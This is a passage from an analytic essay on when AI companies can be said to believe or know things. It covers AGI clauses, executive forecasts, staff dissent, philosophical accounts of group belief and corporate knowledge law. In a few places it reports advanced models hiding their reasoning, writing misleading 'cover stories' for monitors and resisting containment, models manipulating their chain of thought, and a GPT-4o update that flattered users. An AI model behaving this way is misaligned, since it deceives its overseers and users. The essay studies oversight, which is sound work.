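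The two statements are therefore probably compatible, even though they give very different impressions. The report is better evidence of the lab's view on overall acceleration, because it is the lab's considered answer to exactly that question. The interview is decent evidence that the lab's chief executive thinks AI's contribution is important.

Even if Kavukcuoglu had flatly said that AI had greatly accelerated the lab's research from end to end, on the joint acceptance account the October position would still have been the company's until the right people replaced it. It is hard to say who those people are because Google's framework mentions several councils. It is also unclear which group Kavukcuoglu speaks for, since The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* gives him the additional title of Google's Chief AI Architect.

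### Declaring AGI

For several years, OpenAI had a threshold that would count as crossed once its board announced it. The threshold was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. OpenAI said on its website that these rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI. If the board had declared that a system was AGI, Microsoft would have had no licence to that system, which would presumably have been the most valuable one OpenAI had built.

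OpenAI and Microsoft later added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in 2025 that the test, known as "sufficient AGI", would count as met only if Microsoft agreed. OpenAI could therefore have believed that it had built AGI as its charter defines it while still being far from meeting the financial test.

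In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that made a declaration of AGI harder to put into effect and less valuable. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Once it did, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

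OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again in April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so announcing AGI no longer ends the payments early. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

Under the original arrangement, the board was supposed to judge whether a system outperformed people at most valuable work. Declaring AGI would have both stated the board's belief that the system did and put it outside Microsoft's licence. If the directors had declared AGI only to escape the contract, they would have lied about their belief, and Microsoft would probably have had to go to court to get its rights back.

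Conversely, the directors could all have believed that a model was AGI and kept quiet because they needed Microsoft's money. Microsoft's licence would then have continued, even though on a summative account OpenAI believed that it had built AGI.

The 2025 panel's verdict would have settled the legal status without establishing what OpenAI believed, because OpenAI might have disagreed with the outside experts on the panel. The same would be true if an AI company let outsiders decide whether its model had crossed a capability threshold. That could be a very good way to decide when safeguards apply, and it would make the company's own belief matter less.

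Elon Musk asked a court, rather than OpenAI's board, to decide whether the company had reached AGI. He sued OpenAI in California in February 2024, seeking a ruling that GPT-4, its best model at the time, was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, among other claims. As evidence, he cited, in part, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

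Musk treated whether GPT-4 was AGI as a fact that a judge could find. OpenAI's published rules left that decision to the board, in which case GPT-4 was not AGI for the purposes of the licence until the board said it was. A judge might still have been able to step in if the directors had refused in bad faith to call it AGI, and Musk did argue that they had reasons not to decide against Microsoft. The Microsoft paper didn't help him much, since a few researchers' opinion of a model isn't Microsoft's opinion, and those researchers had called the model incomplete.

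No court decided the point. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He filed a new case in federal court that August, and it went to trial in 2026 over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that the company had basically built AGI, or come very close. His casual remark didn't end any payments under the 2025 terms, which were still in force, because no panel had verified the claim. Within days, Altman said he had meant it in a spiritual sense, not a literal one.

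### Forecasts and signed essays

Most statements by AI leaders are not backed by a contract. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his personal blog at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but that did not make Legg's forecast the company's own. He still gave even odds for 2028 in a 2023 interview.

Leaders of the same company also disagree in public. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. If each leader's forecast counted as the company's belief, Google would have held two contradictory beliefs.

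Hassabis's timetable was fairly loose in any case. A few weeks later he predicted that AGI would let people colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). He was the lab's chief executive at the time, but it would be unreasonable to expect Google's capital budget to include spending on galactic colonization.

A company can make clear that a forecast isn't its own. Google DeepMind paid for Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which opens with a notice that the conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the position or endorsement of Google DeepMind". Chief executives seldom give such a disclaimer when they make forecasts in interviews.

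A company can also adopt a leader's forecast. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though he added that it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay in policy recommendations to the White House and wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". A formal submission to a government commits a company in a way that a personal essay doesn't. Anthropic's forecast was also firmer than Amodei's, so anyone who took the essay as the company's view would have underestimated the confidence Anthropic was willing to express.

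It is hardest to tell whether the company shares a belief when a senior person states it in an essay on the company's own website. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "based on internal results" he strongly expected that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". OpenAI published the essay under his name and title in September, with no disclaimer.

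Pachocki switches between "I" and "we". He uses "I" for most of his opinions, including his fear that nobody is ready for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He uses "we" for the company's research strategy, for example when he says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He also promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

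The chief scientist's expectation is his own, but it is unusually good evidence of what people inside OpenAI think, because he has seen the internal results and helps set the research agenda. His sentence about strategy is closer to a report of the company's view, because OpenAI has to act on some strategy and its chief scientist is an obvious person to explain it.

The promise needs the most authority, and Pachocki may not have had enough to make it alone. But OpenAI put the promise on its own website, so readers can reasonably hold the company to it. It would still be hard to catch OpenAI breaking it, because the words "as needed" leave open who decides that a pause is needed, and on what evidence.

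Readers easily miss these differences. Mowshowitz's summary, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, says Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement "in a few years". Pachocki himself says that progress *could* be sustained that far, and he separately forecasts that AI systems will increasingly drive their own development over the next few years. The summary is a fair guess at what he thinks, but someone retelling it could easily attribute the view to the company and write that "OpenAI expects recursive self-improvement in a few years".

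OpenAI's framework attaches duties to the company's forecasts, but Pachocki's essay doesn't amount to a forecast of a Critical model. He names no model and doesn't mention the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Still, if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group later reported that it saw no prospect of a Critical model, it should explain to readers why Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had seemed to expect one.

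The question would be more pressing at Anthropic, where an expectation can be enough to meet the automated-research threshold. If Amodei or McCandlish published an essay saying that he expected AI to double the pace of progress, he would be describing the kind of expectation the policy covers. The essay would express only one officer's expectation and would not be a determination, but the company would find it difficult to keep reporting that it did not expect the pace to double.

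### Reasons to say more, and reasons to say less

Leaders of AI companies have good reasons, most obviously money, to make their technology sound powerful. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to Faisal, investors' worries about that spending had cut its market value by about half a trillion dollars in a single day in October. Kavukcuoglu then told the Financial Times, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier." Nobody is 100% certain of such a thing, so a statement like that is better read as reassurance than as the speaker's actual degree of confidence.

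Public claims also affect hiring. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing all the company's research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", although it could share less later. The email is about openness rather than forecasts, but it shows an AI company's founders choosing a public position partly for its effect on recruits. Talented researchers presumably also like to hear that a major breakthrough is close and that the company recruiting them will make it.

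Regulation can give a company the opposite incentive, to play down its model. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had told them, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." The company may well have believed this, and GPT-3 was weak by later standards, but the claim also helped its case for avoiding stricter regulation.

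Legal liability has a similar effect. After Musk sued, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, assured staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI. Most experts would have agreed. But OpenAI could hardly have said anything else during a lawsuit that depended partly on that question, so the memo is weak evidence of what it would have said otherwise. Plaintiffs now quote leaders' warnings against them, which gives lawyers another reason to edit what leaders say in interviews.

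These pressures fit the Google DeepMind case well. A chief executive talking to a financial newspaper has an incentive to say that AI is helping to build better AI. A company writing a safety report has an incentive to conclude the opposite, because a finding of rapid acceleration would bring demands for more safeguards. Both statements may be sincere, but each is what you would expect given its audience.

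A chief executive's statement is weak evidence of what she believes if she would probably have made it anyway. Suppose she would call AI a major factor in her lab's progress 90% of the time if she believed it, and 60% of the time if she didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she believed it should raise that to only 60% after hearing her say it (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight than a grand warning about superhuman AI, which can double as an advertisement. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main method of checking models for bad intentions by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Among his reasons were that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down. It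 is hard to see what OpenAI gains by telling customers and regulators this, so on this point it is reasonable to think that Pachocki meant what he wrote and that OpenAI, which published it, was willing to stand behind it.

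## What does staff dissent show about what the company believes?

Researchers at AI companies sometimes resign in public, talk to reporters anonymously or post their own estimates of how dangerous AI is. Often they disagree with their company about something other than its verdicts on whether a model has crossed a threshold, though headlines suggest that they don't believe those verdicts.

### Four things to disagree about

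A company announces that its model has not crossed the threshold for helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and four employees object. A biologist has watched a novice get through the hardest steps with the model's help and thinks the verdict is false. A policy writer thinks that "novice" should include second-year biology students, whom the model could clearly help. A statistician thinks the verdict is probably right, but that two days of tests can't establish it. An engineer accepts the verdict but wants to hold the model back anyway because the company's security is weak.

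Only the biologist disputes the model's capability. The policy writer disputes what the threshold means, and some of the staff who first answered yes in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey seem to have done the same without realising it. The statistician questions whether the evidence is good enough, and the engineer disagrees with the response.

Four insiders challenged the company's verdict, but on a summative account, only the biologist's objection is evidence that the company doesn't believe what it announced. The statistician and the engineer still count as believing the verdict, and so does the policy writer if we go by the company's definition.

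### The engineer and the chatbot

In June 2022 The Washington Post published an interview with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing whether it used discriminatory language, and in their conversations it had produced sentences about having feelings and a fear of being turned off. Two senior people at Google looked into his claim and rejected it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July. It said it had reviewed LaMDA eleven times and that his claims were "wholly unfounded".

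Lemoine and his reviewers could read the same transcripts, and they agreed that LaMDA could talk fluently about feelings, but they disagreed about whether this was evidence that it had any. Lemoine said his view was based on his religious beliefs, so he wasn't relying on secret test results. On almost any account of group belief, Google believed that LaMDA was not sentient, and one engineer's conviction does little to change that.

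The case is a useful contrast because Google had no written threshold for sentience and there was no agreed test for it. When staff dispute a capability threshold, there is usually a task the model either can or can't do, so more testing could show who is right.

### Did GPT-4o exceed OpenAI's standard for persuasion?

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had given its safety staff only nine days to test GPT-4o before launching it that May. The first results suggested the model was safe enough to release. After the launch, according to the newspaper, further analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, and staff told senior executives and worked on a fix. OpenAI defended its safety process and its assessment of the model.

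OpenAI published its rating in August, between the launch and the newspaper's story. It rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, as ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk* summarises. The model's text had only just passed from low to medium. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, a medium rating meant that the model was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, and OpenAI could release any model rated medium or lower.

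The anonymous account and the published rating may therefore describe the same result. If the "internal standard" was the line between low and medium, staff found that GPT-4o had crossed it, and OpenAI said so in August. If it was the line between medium and high, the launch broke OpenAI's rule, and the August rating either contradicted the staff's analysis or described the model after the fix. The first explanation is more likely because GPT-4o had barely reached medium, but the newspaper's sources didn't say publicly which line they meant.

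Neither the finding about capability nor the complaint about the evidence from nine days of testing shows that OpenAI disbelieved its verdict when it launched the model, because the analysis came later. Testing was also still going on at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model in phases from early March to late June, about six weeks after the launch.

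In a Sun Journal article about dismayed OpenAI employees, Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed". Accounts from anonymous staff are one of the few ways to check, but outsiders can't easily verify those either.

A year later OpenAI described a dispute among its staff over the same model. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI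 launched the update, soon withdrew it, and called the launch "the wrong call".

The testers disputed the evidence but hadn't fully identified the problem. According to OpenAI, some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI knew about their unease and still believed the update was good enough. Its account is unusually strong evidence about an internal dispute, since the company had no obvious reason to invent a warning it had ignored.

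### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

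Some insider sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denies that many employees have these doubts.

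The employees and their companies disagree mostly about how to respond to what the models can do. They agree that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could easily agree that it has crossed a threshold. The employees' doubts are more about whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed one.

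Even there, staff and executives may not have disagreed yet. The worried employees wanted the companies to hold these models back, and the companies had not released them. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, so part of the story is a prediction about a future decision.

Everything these sources said about particular models is anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of them worked at each company, had used the models themselves, or were repeating what colleagues had told them. "Familiar with the internal debates" could describe a researcher who ran the containment tests or someone who had followed the argument in a chat channel. Mills also spoke to people outside the two companies. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there was a debate, but not what most of the staff thought.

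### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Other employees have spoken under their own names, which makes it easier to ask what they could have known.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but he didn't claim it was fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

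Coxon worked on pretraining, so he was well placed to see how quickly new models were improving and how hard the companies were pushing. He could probably also have read most of Anthropic's August Risk Report, since the company gives a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance. His job wouldn't by itself have told him how the two officers reached their verdict, and what he knew about OpenAI dated from before he left it. His complaint was about the response, so he could have accepted every determination Anthropic made and still resigned.

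Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he personally put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Hubinger used "we" when he said that AI *could* kill everyone but "I personally" when he put the chance above 10%, so it would be wrong to attribute that estimate to Anthropic. His job makes him an excellent source on Anthropic's alignment research, so his statement that there is no plan is more informative than his estimate. The estimate depends on other companies, governments and models nobody has built, and he has much less inside knowledge of these. His estimate is also compatible with thinking that today's models are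 below a threshold. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that he considered current models low-risk.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed. A resignation is therefore poor evidence that someone disagrees with the company about the facts.

People much closer to the final decision also give personal estimates. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Patel (2026) notes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions, so Christiano's belief might count on a summative account even though Hubinger's doesn't. But he is only one director, and his estimate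 means he thinks this outcome probably won't happen.

In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, David Robinson explained that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years because of how the company works. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he led the safety reports for twelve launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one human mistake from causing a disaster.

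Robinson led the writing of safety reports, which meant collecting results from the teams that ran the tests, so he probably knew a lot about how much time they had and what the published versions left out. He may not have been present when leadership made its decisions. Press accounts of his essay don't mention any particular verdict he thought was false. He mainly disputed the company's response, but he also questioned whether a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" can gather good enough evidence.

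*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied by listing tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. This suggests that the tests can stop a launch, though it doesn't show that they catch everything.

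### Who speaks, who leaves and who keeps quiet

The public hears disproportionately from employees who object to what their company is doing, because those who think it is handling its models well have little reason to contact a reporter, and reporters have little reason to write about them. In 2024, shortly after several safety researchers left OpenAI, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after.

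It can be hard to tell whether employees who don't dissent are content or afraid. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had refused to sign, told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. In 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch's story on Robinson's resignation didn't report any connection with those dismissals. The dismissals may still have made other employees more careful about what they said.

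These pressures make it very hard to estimate how common a worry is from the number of people who voice it. Imagine two companies with 1,000 employees each. At one, 100 people are alarmed and a quarter of them talk to a reporter. At the other, 500 are alarmed, but only one in twenty talks because of strict confidentiality rules. The reporter hears from 25 alarmed employees at each company and could write the same story about both.

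Departures can also change the majority view. Suppose a company has ten operative members, of whom six believe that a model has crossed a threshold and four believe that it hasn't. If three of the six resign in protest, most of the remaining members believe that the model hasn't crossed it. On a simple summative account, the company has changed its mind, although none of its members has and nobody has run a new test. The joint acceptance account is more sensible here, because the company's position stays the same until the people with authority replace it.

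Staff opinion also depends on who applies. People who think building powerful AI is reckless mostly don't apply to AI companies. But Anthropic attracts many people because they are worried about AI, so alarm among its staff may reflect whom it hires more than any recent discovery about its models. A change in how many employees are alarmed would be more informative than the number at any one time. An outside organisation could measure this by regularly and anonymously polling everyone with access to the internal results.

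### The finding that never arrived

Even a lone dissenter may have evidence that the company should have taken into account. In a hypothetical company, one safety officer decides whether a model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold. On Monday she receives a report that the model broke into only 1 of 20 well-defended test systems. On Tuesday night the red team, which attacks or misuses the model to find dangers, gives it better tools, and it breaks into 14 of 20. The team saves this result in a database, but nobody tells the officer, and on Wednesday she signs a verdict of "not crossed".

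On both of the simplest accounts, the company believes the verdict. The officer, its only operative member, believes it and has also committed the company to it. The red team disputes the model's capability and is probably right, but that doesn't change what the company believes. It may change whether the belief is *justified*, meaning based on good enough reasons.

Frederick Schmitt and Raul Hakli extended joint acceptance from beliefs to reasons. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* describes both views. Schmitt holds that a group has a reason if and only if its members would openly express willingness to accept it jointly as the group's reason. Hakli holds that a group is justified in believing a claim if it can defend the claim against reasonable challenges, using reasons its members can collectively accept and standards its wider community shares.

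The company would struggle to pass Hakli's test. An outside evaluator could reasonably ask whether anyone had tried the model with better tools. The company couldn't truthfully say no, and saying it hadn't checked would be a weak defence.

Schmitt's test has the stranger result that a dishonest officer can leave the company with a better justified belief than an honest one, because the test depends on what the members *would* accept. An honest officer would have accepted the red team's result as soon as she saw it, so the company arguably has that reason already and its verdict is unjustified. If the officer is dishonest and would have refused to accept the result, the company's reasons don't include it, which leaves only Monday's tests, and those support the verdict.

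Lackey objects that joint acceptance accounts allow this kind of manipulation. In a version of her tobacco case in The Philosophers' Magazine, everyone at Philip Morris knows the evidence about cancer but refuses to accept it as the company's reason to print warnings. Suppose the company does accept one carefully run study, so small that none of the smokers in it happened to fall ill. On a joint acceptance account, the company could then be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. Lackey calls this absurd. She thinks the evidence a group's members have limits what the group can justifiably believe, even if the group refuses to accept that evidence.

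Her alternative, which Schwengerer quotes, has two conditions. First, a significant percentage of the operative members must justifiably believe the claim, for reasons that fit together. Second, if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, their combined evidence would still have to make the claim probable enough. The safety officer may meet the first condition, since she relied on a professional report. The company fails the second because full disclosure would have revealed the 14 successful break-ins. This is true whether the result got lost by accident or someone hid it.

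In a company with thousands of employees, some will always have an odd result that points against the verdict. That needn't make this requirement too demanding, because full disclosure would also bring out the evidence for the verdict, which may outweigh one odd result. A more serious problem is that the officer can't tell whether her company's belief is justified without finding out what everyone else knows.

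### Evidence a company ought to have

Schwengerer tries to keep joint acceptance while meeting Lackey's objection. On his view, only reasons that the operative members accept can justify a group's belief, but evidence that the group *should* have sets an upper limit on how justified the belief can be. We expect a doctor, but not a carpenter, to know the main studies on a treatment's side effects. Similarly, a company that sells a product takes on a duty to know about its dangers.

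A group should have any evidence that is relevant to its role and easily available. Schwengerer measures availability by giving each operative member a weight that depends on the subject. In his example, a finance officer has a weight of 0.75 on financial matters and five other executives have 0.05 each. If the finance officer and one other executive have some financial information, its availability is 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80, even though the other four have never seen it. Members who *ought* to have the information also count.

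Suppose that at the invented company, the safety officer has a weight of 0.8 on cybersecurity and the head of the red team has 0.2. If only the red team has the result, the result's availability is 0.2, and the company could claim that it was hard to get. But if the officer should have asked for the latest results before signing, her weight counts too and the availability is 1. An officer whose job is to make this decision surely should have asked. Schwengerer adds that a group can't make evidence less available by limiting discussion among its members.

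The company's final degree of justification is the lower of two numbers, one based on the evidence it accepted and one based on the evidence it should have had. Evidence the company overlooks can therefore lower this degree but can't raise it. If Monday's tests justify the verdict to degree 0.9 and all the results together justify it only to 0.3, the final degree is 0.3. If Tuesday's test had gone the other way and raised the second number to 0.95, the final degree would have been 0.9.

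Lackey and Schwengerer both blame the company in the tobacco case. Lackey thinks it *has* a reason to print warnings and ignores it, while Schwengerer thinks it doesn't have that reason but should. He admits that his account has moved a long way towards hers. The difference becomes important if someone has to testify about what the company knew, and courts have their own ways of deciding when employees' knowledge counts as their employer's.

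### How a company's knowledge can be undone

In philosophy, a defeater is a belief or doubt that destroys someone's justification for another belief. A rebutting defeater suggests the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater suggests the person formed it in an unreliable way. The red team's result would rebut the verdict. Robinson's complaint, if accurate, undercuts OpenAI's verdicts in general, because hurried work is less reliable even when its conclusions are true.

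A defeater can also be something you already believe or something you only *should* believe. Carter's *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* gives the example of someone on the way to the zoo who carelessly walks past several signs saying it is closed. He no longer knows that the zoo is open, even if he had excellent evidence earlier. The safety officer also overlooked evidence that should have counted against what they believed.

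Carter argues that the joint acceptance account can't explain how a group's beliefs are ever defeated. Applied to the company, his argument about defeaters that a group already believes goes like this:

1. If the company believes "not crossed", its members have committed themselves to acting as if the model has not crossed.
2. The company can come to believe something that counts against the verdict only if at least one member does something to bring this about.
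3. Anyone who does so breaks the commitment.
4. So once the company has the new belief, it no longer has the old one.

A defeater has to exist alongside the belief it defeats. If Carter is right, a company can replace its verdict but can never hold one that its other beliefs undermine.

The third step is the weakest. A red-teamer who records a worrying result is doing the job the company gave her, not acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. Committing to a verdict can easily include committing to keep testing it.

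Carter revises the account in much the same way. He proposes that when members jointly accept a claim, they agree to rely on it only when their evidence is strong enough for the risk, and to update their assessment as they learn more. His example is a committee that ranks three students for scholarships and rates the strength of its evidence 7 out of 10. A member then discovers that one candidate scored 36 on a test, not 27, and has won a high-profile discrimination case. The evidence for the ranking is now weaker, and a mistake would be more serious. In another version, the member learns that the colleague who researched a candidate was barely trying, which weakens the evidence for the ranking but doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

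This fits capability thresholds well. A company that rated its evidence for "not crossed" at 7 out of 10 might rely on the verdict when letting its own staff use the model under supervision, but require a 9 before releasing the model's weights publicly, since nobody can take them back. If the red team's result lowered the rating to 4, the company could not rely on the verdict for either purpose, even before the officer formally withdrew it.

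### Can the company know what its officer doesn't?

The red team's result was stored on the company's own computers, so perhaps the company *knew* that its model had broken into 14 of 20 systems. The philosopher Alexander Bird takes a similar view of science. In his best-known example, a Dr. N. publishes a discovery that attracts little interest. Over the years, everyone who read the paper dies or forgets about it. Then a Professor O. finds it in an index and uses it. Bird thinks the scientific community knew the result even during the years when nobody was aware of it.

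Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote Bird's three requirements for a group that can have social knowledge. The group must regularly produce claims, have ways of making those claims more likely to be true, and use them in its actions or further thinking. An AI company that tests its models, reviews the results and uses them in its decisions meets all three.

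Lackey replies with a sequel in which scientists who have never heard of Dr. N.'s paper come to believe the opposite of its conclusion and approve cancer drugs on that basis. If their belief destroys the community's knowledge, individual minds can end a group's knowledge even though they weren't needed to sustain it, which seems arbitrary. If it doesn't, the community knows something while believing the opposite. The invented company would be in the same position if it knew its model had crossed the threshold but believed, and told its customers, that it hadn't.

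She also doubts that such knowledge could guide what a group does. In another of her cases, 47 members of a United Nations commission each enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this finding to The New York Times before any member knows of it. If the members then voted on whether to fund programmes for Latinos, the finding would not influence their votes.

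Hiller and Randall answer that a vote is the wrong way to draw on what this group knows. Similarly, a person caught off guard may fail to recall an answer they know. If the commission decided in advance that its vote would automatically follow whatever the computer found, its knowledge would guide its action even though no member had learned the result. They conclude that a group knows something when its structure, including its devices, handles the information in a way that suits the group's purposes. Being able to look the information up is neither necessary nor sufficient.

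A company could set up its safety tests like that, with a database that locks a model down whenever a red team records more than ten break-ins. The result would then have changed what the company did on Tuesday night, while the officer was asleep, and Hiller and Randall would have good grounds for saying that the company knew about the break-ins. In the original case, the company acted as if the file didn't exist, so their view gives much less support to the claim that the company knew.

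The same view can explain what a company loses when a researcher resigns. Alarming results may no longer reach the officer if she was the person who noticed them and passed them on. The company would then have lost knowledge, even though her results are still on its server.

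## When does the law say that a company knew or believed something?

A fraud case or a reporting deadline may depend on what a company knew on a certain date, and courts have to decide this even though philosophers haven't agreed about group belief. Courts have used several rules, which can give different answers for the same company on the same date.

A good test case for them is the invented company whose safety officer signed a verdict of "not crossed" without having heard about the red team's 14 break-ins the night before.

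### One employee can be enough

Under ordinary American agency law, a company is generally treated as knowing whatever an employee knows that matters to the employee's job, a rule lawyers call imputation. The leading criminal case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which railroad managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railroad argued that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies act only through people and that many offences would go unpunished if those people's knowledge and purposes didn't count as the company's.

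Under this rule, the invented company knew about the break-ins on Tuesday night, because testing models is the red team's job. The main exception is for an employee who acts entirely against the company, such as an engineer who hides the result to sell it to a rival.

Imputation resembles a summative account in which one member's knowledge is enough for the group to know something. This works for knowledge because nobody can know something false, so a company can take on everything its employees know without contradicting itself. It can't take on all their beliefs in the same way, because if one tester believes the model has crossed the threshold and another believes it hasn't, the company would hold contradictory beliefs.

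### The directing mind

English judges took a much narrower view and looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. The best-known example is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. Tesco argued that it had taken proper care and that the mistake was the fault of "another person", which the law allowed as a defence.

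The House of Lords agreed that the manager was another person, separate from Tesco. He ran one shop among hundreds and took orders from above, so his carelessness did not count as Tesco's. Only the directors, and perhaps people they had given full control of part of the business, could count as the company itself.

This is close to a summative account with very few operative members. The invented company would not know about the break-ins, because its directors didn't. The safety officer's honest belief would count as the company's only if the board had given her full control over threshold decisions.

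The rule favours large companies, because their directors are the least likely to know what happens in any one shop or laboratory. Lord Hoffmann loosened it in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. An investment company's chief investment officer had used its money to buy a large stake in another firm without telling the board. The law required anyone with such a stake to give notice as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. The company said it hadn't known about the stake.

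Hoffmann said a judge should ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to count as the company's, so the answer can differ from rule to rule. The rule in this case was meant to reveal quickly who was buying shares, so the knowledge of the person who bought them for the company was enough. Otherwise a company could escape the duty if its board paid little attention to its investment managers.

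Hoffmann's approach resembles Tuomela's account, except that the operative members change with the legal question. A judge using Hoffmann's approach would probably treat the red team's knowledge as the company's under a law that required prompt reports of dangerous test results. If the law instead prohibited dishonest verdicts, the judge might consider what the officer who signed the verdict believed.

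### Adding up what the staff know

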